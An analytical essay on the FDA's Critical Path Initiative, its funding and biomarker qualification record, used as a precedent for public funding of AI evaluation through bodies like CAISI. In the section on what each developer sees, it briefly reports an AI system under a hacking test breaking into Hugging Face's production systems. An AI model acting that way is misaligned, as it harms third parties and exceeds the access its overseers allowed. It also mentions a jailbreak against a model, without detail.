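# The FDA Critical Path Initiative as a precedent for funding AI evaluation science

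## What the FDA argued in 2004

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. In March 2004 it launched the Critical Path Initiative to improve the methods developers use to test new medical products. Does the initiative's history show that governments should fund a science of AI evaluation, meaning research on how to measure what AI systems can do, how they behave and how far anyone can trust a test result?

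The initiative's founding document is the FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004). The agency used "critical path" to mean the steps that take a medical product from laboratory prototype to patients. It argued that the science of discovering products had advanced quickly while the science of testing them had barely changed, so developers had to use "the tools of the last century to evaluate this century's advances".

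### A falling success rate

According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *What Ever Happened to Critical Path* (2006), research spending by industry and by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, had more than doubled since 1993. Yet from 2000 onwards, companies around the world submitted fewer new drugs to regulators. Investment per successful launch rose 55 percent in about five years, from $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* (Mahajan and Gupta, 2010). Almost all of that increase came after the discovery stage, on the critical path.

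The FDA estimated that a compound entering Phase 1, the first trials in humans, had an 8 percent chance of reaching the market, compared with a historical rate of about 14 percent. At 8 percent, a company has to take twelve or thirteen compounds into human trials for each one it sells, rather than about seven, and the one success has to pay for the rest. Most compounds that failed were unsafe or ineffective, and late failures cost far more than early ones. The FDA cited an estimate that a 10 percent improvement in predicting failures before human trials could save $100 million per drug.

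The FDA took the success rates from a trade magazine article and the $100 million from the Boston Consulting Group, not from its own files. It also restated the fall from 14 to 8 percent as a weaker claim, from a different source, that a drug entering trials in 2000 was no more likely to succeed than one entering in 1985. Part of that comparison has to be a projection, because most drugs that entered trials in 2000 were probably still in them when the FDA published. Even the fastest HIV drugs took three and a half years to reach the market.

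There is better evidence that the early tests were poor at screening out ineffective drugs. Pharmaceutical Executive described a McKinsey analysis of almost 300 failures in Phase 3, the large and expensive final trials. Half of those drugs had done no better than a placebo. A McKinsey analyst thought only five percent should fail at that stage for that reason.

*The FDA Critical Path Initiative and Its Influence on New Drug Development* (Woodcock and Woosley, 2008) lists three other explanations people gave for the slump: genomics was still too immature to help, companies had made poor business decisions, and regulators demanded too much. Janet Woodcock directed the initiative at the FDA, and Raymond Woosley ran a nonprofit set up to work on it, so neither was a neutral observer. The first explanation is a problem for the FDA's thesis. The agency conceded that scientists understood genes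 and pathways much better than whole organisms. If tests predict badly because nobody understands the disease, better tests have to wait for more basic research, and a separate programme for tools can give only limited help.

### What developers have to show

The FDA divided the critical path into three dimensions, and a product can fail on any of them.

To assess safety, developers relied on animal toxicology and on observing trial participants, methods that had changed little in decades. One company estimated that liver toxicity alone had cost it more than $2 billion in failed drugs over ten years. The tests also predicted harms that never appeared in people, which probably led developers to abandon some good drugs.

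Medical utility means that the product benefits patients. Animal models predicted this poorly for many diseases, so developers had to risk large human trials without good evidence that the product would work. Industrialization, the dimension that the FDA thought scientists most underrated, means turning a laboratory concept into a product that a factory can make with consistent quality. When safety problems arose with adenovirus vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into patients' cells, the agency and its partners produced a reference standard against which different laboratories could characterize their vectors.

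Because safety problems caused so much of the delay, some people had proposed lowering the safety standards. The FDA refused, citing wide agreement that nobody should start human trials without reasonable assurance of safety, and the public's expectation that the risks of marketed products are well understood. It also argued that the proposal mistook the cause of the delay, because regulators who cannot measure a risk precisely tend to set cautious standards. With more precise tests, they could reject bad products sooner and approve good ones faster without accepting more harm. Woodcock and Woosley describe the initiative's thesis as using better science to answer both critics who said the FDA stifled innovation and those who said its standards were too low. The argument assumes that new tests will settle more doubts than they raise, but a more sensitive test can also detect signals that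 nobody yet knows how to interpret.

### Tools as a separate kind of research

Governments were already trying to speed up medicine through translational research, which moves discoveries from the laboratory into early human studies. The FDA wanted a different kind of research, which it called critical path research, to produce publicly available tests, standards, computer models and trial methods that many developers can use. For kidney disease, basic research might show how a protein contributes to the disease, and translational research might turn that finding into a drug and try it in a few patients. Critical path research would establish that a certain protein in urine reveals kidney damage early, whichever drug caused it. This field is more broadly called regulatory science, which is research that produces the tools, standards and methods for judging whether a product is safe and works.

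The urine protein is a biomarker, a measurable sign of a biological process or of a response to treatment. Some biomarkers can serve as surrogate endpoints, which trials measure in place of the outcome patients care about because researchers expect them to predict it. The FDA's best example was HIV drugs. The agency agreed to judge them by counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, and later by the amount of virus in the blood, so companies no longer had to wait to see which patients fell ill or died.

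Woodcock and Woosley stress that most uses of a biomarker are less demanding than replacing the real outcome. A genetic test, for example, might only identify the patients who belong in a trial. They describe qualification as determining what a biomarker means clinically in a specific context. In regulatory practice, it is the FDA's formal finding that any developer may rely on a tool for a stated purpose. The evidence required depends on that purpose and its conditions, which together are called the tool's context of use. For a promising biomarker, the FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* set out four steps: collect the existing data on how the marker tracks patients' outcomes, compare its performance in past trials with that of current measures, identify the gaps, and look for planned trials that could fill them.

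Pharmaceutical Executive reported that the FDA had no central record of the surrogate endpoints its medical officers had accepted over the years, and that when the agency surveyed the officers, they did not substantially agree on what "surrogate endpoint" meant.

### Why a public body

The FDA's case for a public role starts with the fact that a test one company pays to develop can also help its competitors. A reliable early test for liver damage, for example, helps every company whose drugs might harm the liver. So each company has reason to keep its own tests private or wait for somebody else's. Woodcock contrasted this with electronics, where firms share a basic platform and keep only their own innovation secret. In biomedicine, she told Pharmaceutical Executive, innovations "have been kept locked up". Public funders did not fill the gap either, because the NIH paid for discovery and universities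 followed the NIH. Woodcock and Woosley summarize the FDA's analysis by saying that "no one is charged" with improving the science of development.

The FDA also argued that it had information that companies and academics lacked. A company knows little about why its rivals' products failed, and academics cannot see the confidential data at all. The FDA oversees every human trial of an experimental medical product in the United States, so its reviewers see the same problem recur across companies that never speak to each other. The agency also claimed to hold the world's largest collection of laboratory and animal results linked to what later happened in people. Four years later, however, Woodcock and Woosley admitted that most of this information could not be used in its current form except to document the programme it came from.

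The last part of the FDA's argument was its own authority. A new test is of little use to a developer if the regulator ignores its results. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the initiative says that the agency sets the scientific standards for product development, so only the agency can make a new tool the accepted way to prove safety or effectiveness. Because the agency sells no products, it can also bring competitors together.

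This is a good argument for the FDA as convener and judge, but a weaker one for public money, because only the point about shared benefits bears on who should pay, and the FDA asked for no particular sum. Its closest evidence on funding was its Orphan Products programme, which gave developers of treatments for rare diseases $150,000 to $300,000 a year for up to three years. Between 1989 and 2003 the agency approved 36 products from the programme, 23 of them novel drugs. That is a respectable return on small grants, although it works out at fewer than two novel drugs a year when the FDA was approving 20 to 40. The grants also went to individual products, so they provide little evidence on whether public money can produce good shared tests.

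For AI, the points about information and authority probably matter most. The FDA has both because the law requires companies to show it their trial data and bars them from selling a drug without its approval. A public body without such powers could still pay for tests, but it would see fewer failures and could not make anyone use the results.

### Two shared tools

The FDA's own scientists had already built one of the tools it described. A trial of an imaging device measures the device and the people reading the images at the same time, and two radiologists often disagree about the same scan. The FDA cited work from 2003 by Wagner, Beiden and Campbell on "multiple-reader, multiple-case" analysis, which separates these sources of error. Suppose that *R* readers each read images from the same *N* patients, made with both an old device and a new one. In simplified form, the uncertainty in the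 measured difference between the devices is

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma_c^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{rc}^2}{NR}$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ is how much the difference varies from patient to patient, $\sigma_r^2$ is how much it varies from reader to reader, and $\sigma_{rc}^2$ is the variation specific to a given reader with a given patient. Adding readers shrinks the last two terms, while adding patients does not shrink the middle one, and it is usually much easier to find another radiologist than another thousand patients. The FDA released the analysis software publicly and said that it let developers cut the size of imaging trials by as much as 60 percent, but gave no average. The software is a very clear example of a shared tool because it only had to be developed once and any manufacturer can use it.

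The second example needed far more money. Many people believed that digital mammography would detect breast cancer more accurately than film, but testing this would take a study of about 40,000 patients, which no manufacturer could run. The FDA proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under a common protocol. Investigators could pool the results to compare digital with film, and each company could use the results for its own machine. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, agreed to conduct the study.

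The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2005. According to the NCI's fact sheet *Digital vs. Film Mammography in the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST)*, the investigators enrolled 49,528 women at 33 sites in the United States and Canada. Each woman had a digital and a film mammogram on the same day, and a different radiologist read each one. In *Breast Keynote Speaker*, Pisano (2005), who led the trial, reported complete data for 42,760 of the women.

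Across all the women in the trial, digital and film were about equally accurate. Digital did better in women under 50, women with dense breasts, and women before or around menopause. In dense breasts, it caught 70 percent of cancers, compared with 55 percent for film. The companies needed to pool their patients because only 335 women in the entire trial received a cancer diagnosis. A single company with a quarter of the patients would have had about 84 cases from which to detect a modest difference. Earlier trials, each with one type of machine and far fewer women, had found no significant difference.

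The shared trial did not show that digital mammography was better overall, as many had hoped, but it gave doctors a more useful answer about whom the machines help. The subgroup results deserve more caution than the overall one, because a later comparison of nearly 330,000 women, summarised in NEJM Clinician, again found no meaningful overall difference but found the advantage in sensitivity in a different group, women aged 60 to 69. By then 70 percent of US mammography machines were digital, up from about 8 percent in 2005.

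The FDA wrote in 2004 that the companies and the NCI had shared the costs, but the cash seems to have been almost entirely public. The fact sheet puts the total at about $26 million, and AuntMinnie's *U.S. to fund multicenter digital mammography study*, a radiology news report from before the trial began, gives the NCI's grant as $26.3 million. The companies may have contributed equipment or other help outside that total.

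### The 2006 list

The FDA had promised to follow its diagnosis with a list of specific research projects, and Pharmaceutical Executive noted that readers expected it within months. It took two years. More than 100 groups commented on the 2004 report, and the agency asked its own reviewers which technical problems they saw across the industry. The FDA's *Critical Path Opportunities Report & List* (2006) came out in March of that year with 76 projects under six priorities, which the FDA's *Critical Path Initiative 2009* (2009) names as follows:

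- better evaluation tools, chiefly biomarkers
- streamlined clinical trials
- bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse biological and clinical data
- modern manufacturing
- products for urgent public health needs
- at-risk populations, chiefly children

*FDA Unveils Critical Path Opportunities List Outlining Blueprint To Modernizing Medical Product* (Kram, 2006) reports that the people the FDA consulted agreed that biomarkers and clinical trials mattered most. The first project on the list was biomarker qualification, the process for deciding when a biomarker is good enough to use. Other projects were more concrete, such as finding an immune response that shows a vaccine has protected someone.

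The FDA reported an expert estimate that the projects, if completed, would modernize drug development by 2010. It planned for companies, universities and other agencies to lead most of them, with the FDA as adviser and broker. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in its drug centre, told Pharmaceutical Executive that the agency could share its knowledge of the problems and decide whether a tool was acceptable, but could not bring "monetary resources and personnel resources."

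## What was funded and what it produced

### The money

The initiative had no budget of its own for its first two years. The National Academies workshop presentation *Building a National Framework for the Establishment of Regulatory Science* gives its funding up to 2009. Dombrowski's trade press report *FDA Regulatory Science Infrastructure Gets $25 Million Push In Budget* gives the 2010 figure.

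| Fiscal year | Funding |
|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | none |
| 2006 | $0.75 million (listed as an external grant) |
| 2007 | $5.94 million |
| 2008 | $13.5 million |
| 2009 | $6 million |
| 2010 | $16 million |

The FDA's fact sheet *Paving the Pathway for Innovation* gives only $7.5 million for 2008. This was probably an addition to the 2007 level of $5.94 million, since the two add up to $13.44 million. Andrew von Eschenbach (2008), then the FDA commissioner, also told a Senate subcommittee that Congress had "appropriated increases" for the initiative that year. According to the FDA's *The Critical Path Initiative* (2009), Congress had never funded it directly before 2008, so the 2007 money presumably came from the agency's general budget. The drop in 2009 is harder to explain, and the figure for that year may count only part of the money.

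The amounts were small, whatever the exact figures. The initiative received under 0.4 percent of the FDA's $1.6 billion appropriation for 2007. The amounts in the table up to 2009 total about $26 million, about the cost of the digital mammography trial alone. The table leaves out staff time, though, and according to the fact sheet, the FDA supported the initiative largely through existing resources.

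The FDA also spread the money thinly. In 2008 it supported more than 50 projects, so even if the whole $13.5 million went to them, they received less than $270,000 each on average. By then the initiative covered everything the FDA regulates, including food and veterinary products. Its central office was working on Sentinel, a system for monitoring the safety of products already on sale, and on replacing the agency's paper records. Both are useful to a regulator, but they are quite different from the shared tests for developers that the FDA had called for in 2004.

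In November 2007 a panel of advisers and outside experts reached much the same diagnosis as the FDA and blamed a lack of money. The FDA Science Board's *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007) found that the agency's methods of evaluation had "remained largely unchanged over the last half century". The commissioner had asked the panel only about science and technology, but it concluded that it could not separate the gaps in these from two decades of inadequate funding. It also found clinical trial data stored in warehouses as piles of paper with no backup, which helps explain why the FDA could not use much of the information it had boasted of having. The panel thought the parts of drug and device review that companies pay for through user fees might have escaped the general weakness.

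The board then recommended an extra $375 million for 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA FY2009 Appropriations* (2008). In June 2008 Congress gave the FDA a supplement of $150 million, more than ten times the initiative's budget that year. The largest part, $67 million, went to the food programme.

### How C-Path works

The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), the nonprofit that Woosley ran, was the main outside organisation building the tools. The University of Arizona and the research institute SRI International founded it in 2005 with advice from the FDA. C-Path acts as a neutral party among companies that would otherwise keep their data from each other. For each problem, it forms a consortium whose members share data and check each other's methods. Regulators advise the consortium during the work, and the consortium then submits the resulting tool to them. One early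 project, with the University of Utah, helped work out how to adjust doses of the blood thinner warfarin to a patient's genes, and the FDA credits it with a change to the drug's label.

C-Path says its work is funded by government agencies, charitable foundations and member companies. In the 2025 accounts, summarised in C-Path's *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025), the FDA and its parent department provided $20.7 million, or 43 percent, and non-government sources provided $27.3 million. The public share was down from the 54 percent reported in C-Path (2024) because non-government funding had grown by about $11 million while public funding had hardly changed. Public money therefore seems to have sustained a shared institution for two decades and attracted substantial private funding, though these figures don't measure what the institution produced.

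### The kidney markers

Doctors usually look for kidney damage by measuring creatinine and urea nitrogen, waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys stop clearing them. Connor, Roberts and Tong (2024) point out in *Drug-induced kidney injury* that neither test detects an injury until the kidneys have lost a significant part of their function. They attribute 8 percent of drug failures before human trials and 9 percent of failures during them to kidney injury.

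C-Path's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium set out to find better tests for kidney damage. The FDA's fact sheet lists 16 member companies, including Merck, Novartis and Pfizer. Between June 2007 and January 2008, the consortium sent American and European regulators data on seven markers in urine. According to a European Medicines Agency summary, the consortium claimed that the markers tracked damage visible in kidney tissue, that all seven added information to the standard blood tests, and that six outperformed at least one of those tests.

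Both regulators accepted the seven markers for laboratory safety studies in 2008, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*. The acceptance was narrow, since the FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* concerns their use in rats.

Extending the work from rats to people took another ten years, probably in part because scientists can examine a rat's kidneys under a microscope after a study but cannot do this with healthy volunteers. The FDA continued to fund some of the work, including a research contract that C-Path's *US Food and Drug Administration Awards Critical Path Institute Three Grants* (2016) describes. In 2018 the agency qualified a panel of six markers, only three of which had been among the original seven. Its context of use is limited to Phase 1 trials with healthy volunteers, where developers may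 use the panel alongside the traditional tests when they already have reason to suspect that the drug could injure the kidney's tubules.

Companies have used the panel's markers to help decide on doses and whether to continue with a drug, according to case studies in a paper that C-Path (2026) describes. The paper also reports that more registered trials have named the markers as safety measures since 2018. Employees of C-Path and companies in the consortium wrote the paper, and such case studies tend to be successes, so it is good evidence that the panel is useful to some developers but weak evidence of its overall effect.

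In May 2026, eight years after qualification, the FDA asked companies and academics for more data on the same six markers (Federal Register, 2026). It still wanted to establish how much the markers vary between people and within one person, what range to expect in different groups, how quickly the levels change, and how well they predict injury compared with the conventional tests. It said that companies regard such data as exploratory and do not always submit them, and that those collecting the data follow different protocols, sometimes with assays that may not be valid. A week after the July deadline, the public docket showed four comments. That may understate the response, because companies could send their data through confidential drug files.

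Much of the evidence on these markers never reached the FDA, which was asking for it to be submitted voluntarily. This weakens the agency's 2004 argument that it sees what no company can.

### Few tools, slowly

The kidney panel is one of the successes. Since the 21st Century Cures Act put qualification into law in December 2016, a developer has had to pass three stages: a letter of intent, a qualification plan, and a full package of evidence. In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined every biomarker project in the FDA's public database on 1 July 2025. They work at Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants more resources for the programme.

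Of the 99 projects listed, the FDA had accepted 61 into the programme, and about half of those had got no further than the letter of intent. The FDA had qualified eight biomarkers, the latest in 2018, all reviewed under the process that preceded the Act. Five of the accepted projects aimed at a surrogate endpoint, and the FDA had qualified none of them. Eight out of 61 is not a final success rate, because some of the other projects were recent and still in progress.

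The FDA's reviews ran late. The agency aims to answer a letter of intent within three months, but the median was six. For the 12 letters that arrived after it published its targets in November 2020, the median was 13.4 months. Qualification plans took a median of 14 months to review. Collins and colleagues count this as seven months over the target, but other accounts of the FDA's guidance give the target as six months, which would make it eight. Only 13 plans had usable dates, and some of the reviews predate the targets. Developers took even longer to write the plans, with a median of 32 months after the FDA accepted their letter, and 47 months if the plan was for a surrogate endpoint, so faster reviews alone would not have made the process quick.

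The programme's results improved a little soon afterwards. The FDA qualified three more biomarkers in the last two months of 2025, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*. One is a blood enzyme that helps assess liver injury, a problem the FDA had singled out in 2004. Another is an AI tool for reading liver biopsies. The third is bone mineral density, the programme's first surrogate endpoint. Osteoporosis trials can now use it to assess whether a drug reduces fracture risk without waiting for fractures to occur. Its qualification came almost a year later than expected.

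As of 1 January 2026, the FDA had qualified 20 drug development tools: 11 biomarkers, eight measures of how patients feel or function, and one animal model (FDA, 2026). Another 151 were in development. The experts the FDA cited in 2006 expected its list of 76 projects to modernize drug development by 2010. The numbers of tools and projects are not directly comparable, since many of the projects could succeed without a formal qualification, but nothing in the later record suggests that the experts' estimate was close.

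### Whether anyone used the tools

A tool can also complete the process and then make little difference. In *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among clinical outcome assessments, which are mostly questionnaires about patients' symptoms and daily lives. Most of the team works at Genentech, a drug company that has to deal with the programme. They searched the FDA's approval documents for every questionnaire it had qualified.

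By October 2024 the FDA had qualified seven of 86 outcome measures, taking about six years for each. Three of the seven had helped assess 11 medicines. None had served as a primary endpoint, the main result used to judge whether a trial succeeded. Four of the seven came from C-Path, and Yang and colleagues found no approval that used any of those four. It is a little early to consider them failures, because the FDA qualified them between 2017 and 2020, and a trial designed around one of them might not have led to an approval by 2024.

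Even the uses that were found are hard to credit to qualification. The most popular measure, the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire for heart failure, dates from 2000. It figured in the FDA's assessment of a new drug as early as 2003, but the FDA didn't qualify it until 2020. Drug companies were already using it because it was a good questionnaire, and they would presumably have continued without qualification.

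The FDA also limited the value of its own decisions. It qualified the questionnaires for "exploratory use" and said they needed more development. When one company asked to use a qualified lung disease questionnaire as a secondary endpoint, which counts for less than a primary one, the agency advised keeping it exploratory. Meanwhile, the labels of three lung drugs cited a different questionnaire that had never been through the programme. The FDA's medical device centre, by contrast, had qualified the Kansas City questionnaire as a primary or secondary endpoint. This large difference between two parts of the same agency suggests that the value of a qualification depends on how much weight the reviewers who later judge the product give it.

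### Is the problem money?

The simplest defence of the programme is that nobody funded it properly. Collins and colleagues note that it has no funding mechanism, whereas user fees support ordinary drug reviews. Michael Montalto, who helped take the liver biopsy tool through a five-year qualification, told Pink Sheet that the lack of dedicated staff led to long gaps between stages. FDA officials also said in December 2025 that projects wait when the right experts are unavailable. The Science Board had similarly observed in 2007 that work supported by user fees was in better shape. The next user-fee agreement, for 2028 to 2032, may not change much. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports a plan to integrate lessons from biomarker qualification into routine review, but mentions no dedicated money for it.

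Another reply is that the figure of 11 qualified biomarkers greatly understates how many the FDA relies on. Developers most often establish a new biomarker within a single drug's development programme, and the FDA judges it along with the drug. The agency also keeps a list of surrogate endpoints that have supported approvals, as AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* points out. But accepting this reply means giving up on shared tools, because a company that validates a measure for its own drug usually keeps the supporting data to itself.

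Woodcock, who has since left the FDA, still thinks the tools are underfunded. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing Oncology Endpoints* reports that she argued at a February 2026 meeting that the main constraint is evidence, which is expensive to produce, and that the NIH might have to pay for more of it. Her complaint has hardly changed since 2008. In a 2016 video quoted by AgencyIQ, she said of biomarkers that "there's really no one in charge of developing them". She also told the 2026 meeting that outside groups would have to lead for the next few years after the FDA's recent staff losses.

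More money would probably shorten the reviews and pay for some missing studies, but it is less clear that it would make companies take part. John Stone, who helped write the Cures Act as a congressional aide, said that early drafts had included a separate proprietary pathway, which industry favoured and the FDA opposed for lack of resources. Enthusiasm faded once only the public pathway was left. Montalto added that companies hesitate to include an experimental marker in a trial because the results could count against their drug. These are versions of the problem the FDA described in 2004. After twenty years of consortia, that problem had shrunk in some areas, such as kidney safety, but had not gone away.

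### Drug approvals

US approvals of new drugs rose in the 2010s, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much the initiative contributed, and one would be difficult to make. The FDA Science Board's *Mission Possible* (2015) lists other changes since 2007: new legal powers, more money from Congress and from user fees, new scientific offices and collaborations, and faster reviews. Knowledge of the underlying biology had also advanced. By comparison, the FDA had qualified only a handful of biomarkers by 2015, and most drugs approved that year had entered human trials long before.

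The likely effect of any one tool is also small. The FDA estimated in 2004 that 8 of every 100 compounds entering human trials reach the market. If kidney injury caused 9 percent of the 92 failures, a perfect kidney test would remove about eight compounds before trials began, raising the success rate from 8 percent to 8.7 percent (8 of the remaining 92). Real markers are not perfect, and the 2018 panel is used only after trials have started. A perfect test might also save a few good drugs that developers now abandon because of false alarms, but this calculation does not count them.

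Approval counts are the wrong measure for a safety test. If the kidney panel leads a company to drop a harmful drug in Phase 1, the company saves money and perhaps protects volunteers, but the number of approvals stays the same or falls. A better study would compare how early failing drugs were dropped in programmes that used the panel and in similar ones that did not. That would require records from many companies of who measured the markers and what happened next. The FDA was still trying to collect much of the underlying data in 2026.

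## The case for a similar programme for AI evaluation

People who want more public money for AI testing make much the same complaint as the FDA did in 2004. "AI capabilities are growing rapidly, but the capacity to check these systems is not," writes Jake Taylor (2026) in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. In 2023 Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Taylor compares current AI testing to inspecting a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line, when inspectors can tell that the wafer failed but not which step went wrong. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, says the government needs a team that can "produce answers the market won't".

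The government already makes decisions that ought to depend on such answers. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after another company found a jailbreak, or a way around the model's safeguards. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, objects that no systematic evaluation had found Fable riskier than other models. This fits the FDA's argument that regulators who cannot measure a risk precisely tend to be overcautious. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order and its results had little influence, so better tests might not have changed the decision.

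### Who gains from a better test

The FDA's argument began with the point that a test one company pays for also helps its rivals. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue the same about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks on which developers compare models. In their model, system *i* gets a score of

$$s_i = q_i + \xi_i + \frac{\epsilon_i}{B}$$

where $q_i$ is the system's true quality, $\xi_i$ is systematic bias (the system may have seen the questions in training, for example), $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, and $B$ is the benchmark's validity. Spending on better questions raises $B$, which makes the scores more informative for everyone who reads them. But the producer captures only a fraction $\alpha$ of the social value $V(B)$, so it invests an amount $I$, at cost $C(I)$, only up to the point where

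$$\alpha \, V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

Society would be better off if a benchmark's producer kept spending until an extra dollar added only a dollar of value to society as a whole. A producer who captures only part of that value stops sooner, and the shortfall can be large. If a benchmark's value rises with the square root of spending, a producer who captures half the value will spend only a quarter of the ideal amount.

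Esposito and Zhang assume that $\alpha$ is below one rather than measuring it, and it probably varies a lot between tests. A developer can use a good score on a coding benchmark to sell its model. A test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons earns the developer much less and may delay a release. Drug companies, by contrast, save money when a test leads them to drop a bad compound early. So the case for public money is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities, which developers may have the least reason to welcome. The Institute for Progress thinks industry already excels at testing general capabilities, and its plans for CAISI assign few staff to that work.

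Some AI companies support public funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, led a coalition letter asking for more money for NIST, and AI companies were among its two dozen signatories. This is weak evidence, since signing a letter takes little effort and NIST also does a lot of work outside AI.

### What each developer sees

The next step of the FDA's argument, that no company can learn from its rivals' failures, is only partly true of AI. A drug company cannot examine a compound that a rival abandoned, but an AI developer can usually pay to test a rival's released model. The developer still cannot see the rival's unreleased models, internal test results or accidents.

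Taylor gives an example from the summer of 2026. During a test of hacking ability, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it, but OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test. Each company had half the evidence, so a body that heard promptly from both might have made the connection sooner.

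CAISI could be that body. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary gave it a narrower focus on national security and foreign models. It tests American and foreign systems, helps write voluntary standards and advises other agencies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had testing agreements with developers including Google, Microsoft and xAI. But developers give it access voluntarily, and no developer or agency has to act on the results.

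Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, but it seems to achieve more. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that a public body can examine models from several developers without the FDA's legal powers, at least while developers want its help.

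CAISI also has to share what it learns. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Taylor wants it to publish some evaluations and keep others classified. He answers the usual objection, that publication shows adversaries what to evade, by pointing out that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public too. The analogy is imperfect, because a cipher can stay secure when everyone knows how it works, but a developer can train a model on published questions. Esposito and Zhang's proposal to publish the procedures and protect the questions is a better answer.

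### The budgets

CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Congress provided up to $10 million of this, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. C-Path received $20.7 million from the FDA and its parent department in its 2025 accounts, so one nonprofit building medical tools gets more federal money than the government's main AI testing body. CAISI also has to use its money to run tests, not just develop them. But Congress set aside $55 million for AI research and measurement across NIST in 2026, including CAISI's $10 million, and some of the rest also supports better tests.

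Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which implies a British budget of a little under $90 million a year. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That looks too high, since it is nine or ten times the British budget, while total US federal spending is roughly four times Britain's.

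In May 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI after talking to evaluation organizations and comparing staff numbers with Britain's. A "limited" CAISI would run basic tests for $26 million a year. An "equipped" one could do everything set out for it in the administration's AI Action Plan for $84 million. Only $24.6 million of that is for developing evaluations and standards, the part most like the Critical Path Initiative. The estimate assumes that a test can be used for many years before it needs a major update, so $24.6 million is too little if Esposito and Zhang are right to expect benchmarks to wear out and become more expensive to replace.

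The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" that could warn the president directly about AI threats. Some tests require full access to a model's internal parameters, so the center would need computers secure enough to keep foreign governments from stealing the company models it holds. This is a sensible design for a security agency, but much of its funding would go to protection and emergency response rather than better tests.

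The Federation of American Scientists' other proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, is closer to C-Path. It calls for a research centre that the government would fund and an outside organization would run. Its researchers could publish, and it could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

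| Proposal | Annual cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, limited CAISI | $26 million | basic tests and standards |
| Institute for Progress, equipped CAISI | $84 million | all the tasks in the AI Action Plan |
| Federation of American Scientists, CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | secure testing and emergency warnings |
| Federation of American Scientists, pilot laboratory | a few tens of millions | measurement research on a small scale |
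| Federation of American Scientists, full laboratory | no estimate; compared with an existing $130 million institute | measurement research, standards and security |

Developers could pay for the testing instead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. C-Path has a similar problem, since more than half its money comes from non-government sources, including member companies. But the FDA decides whether C-Path's tools are good enough, and nobody has that role in AI yet.

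### What Congress has done

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to put CAISI into law under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. It also calls for a measurement research programme and would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts at higher pay.

The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman also wanted more. Transformer attributes the figure to a House procedural rule that set a $20 million ceiling. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January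 2027.

An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked to increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. The House version of the spending bill would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14 percent from 2026, to $725 million, so CAISI could grow while the laboratories whose measurement expertise it draws on shrink. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NIST $1.1 billion and names AI among the priorities, but has no figure for CAISI. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the two chambers were still negotiating in early December, with temporary funding due to expire on 11 December.

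### Funding tests without licensing models

Other bills go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

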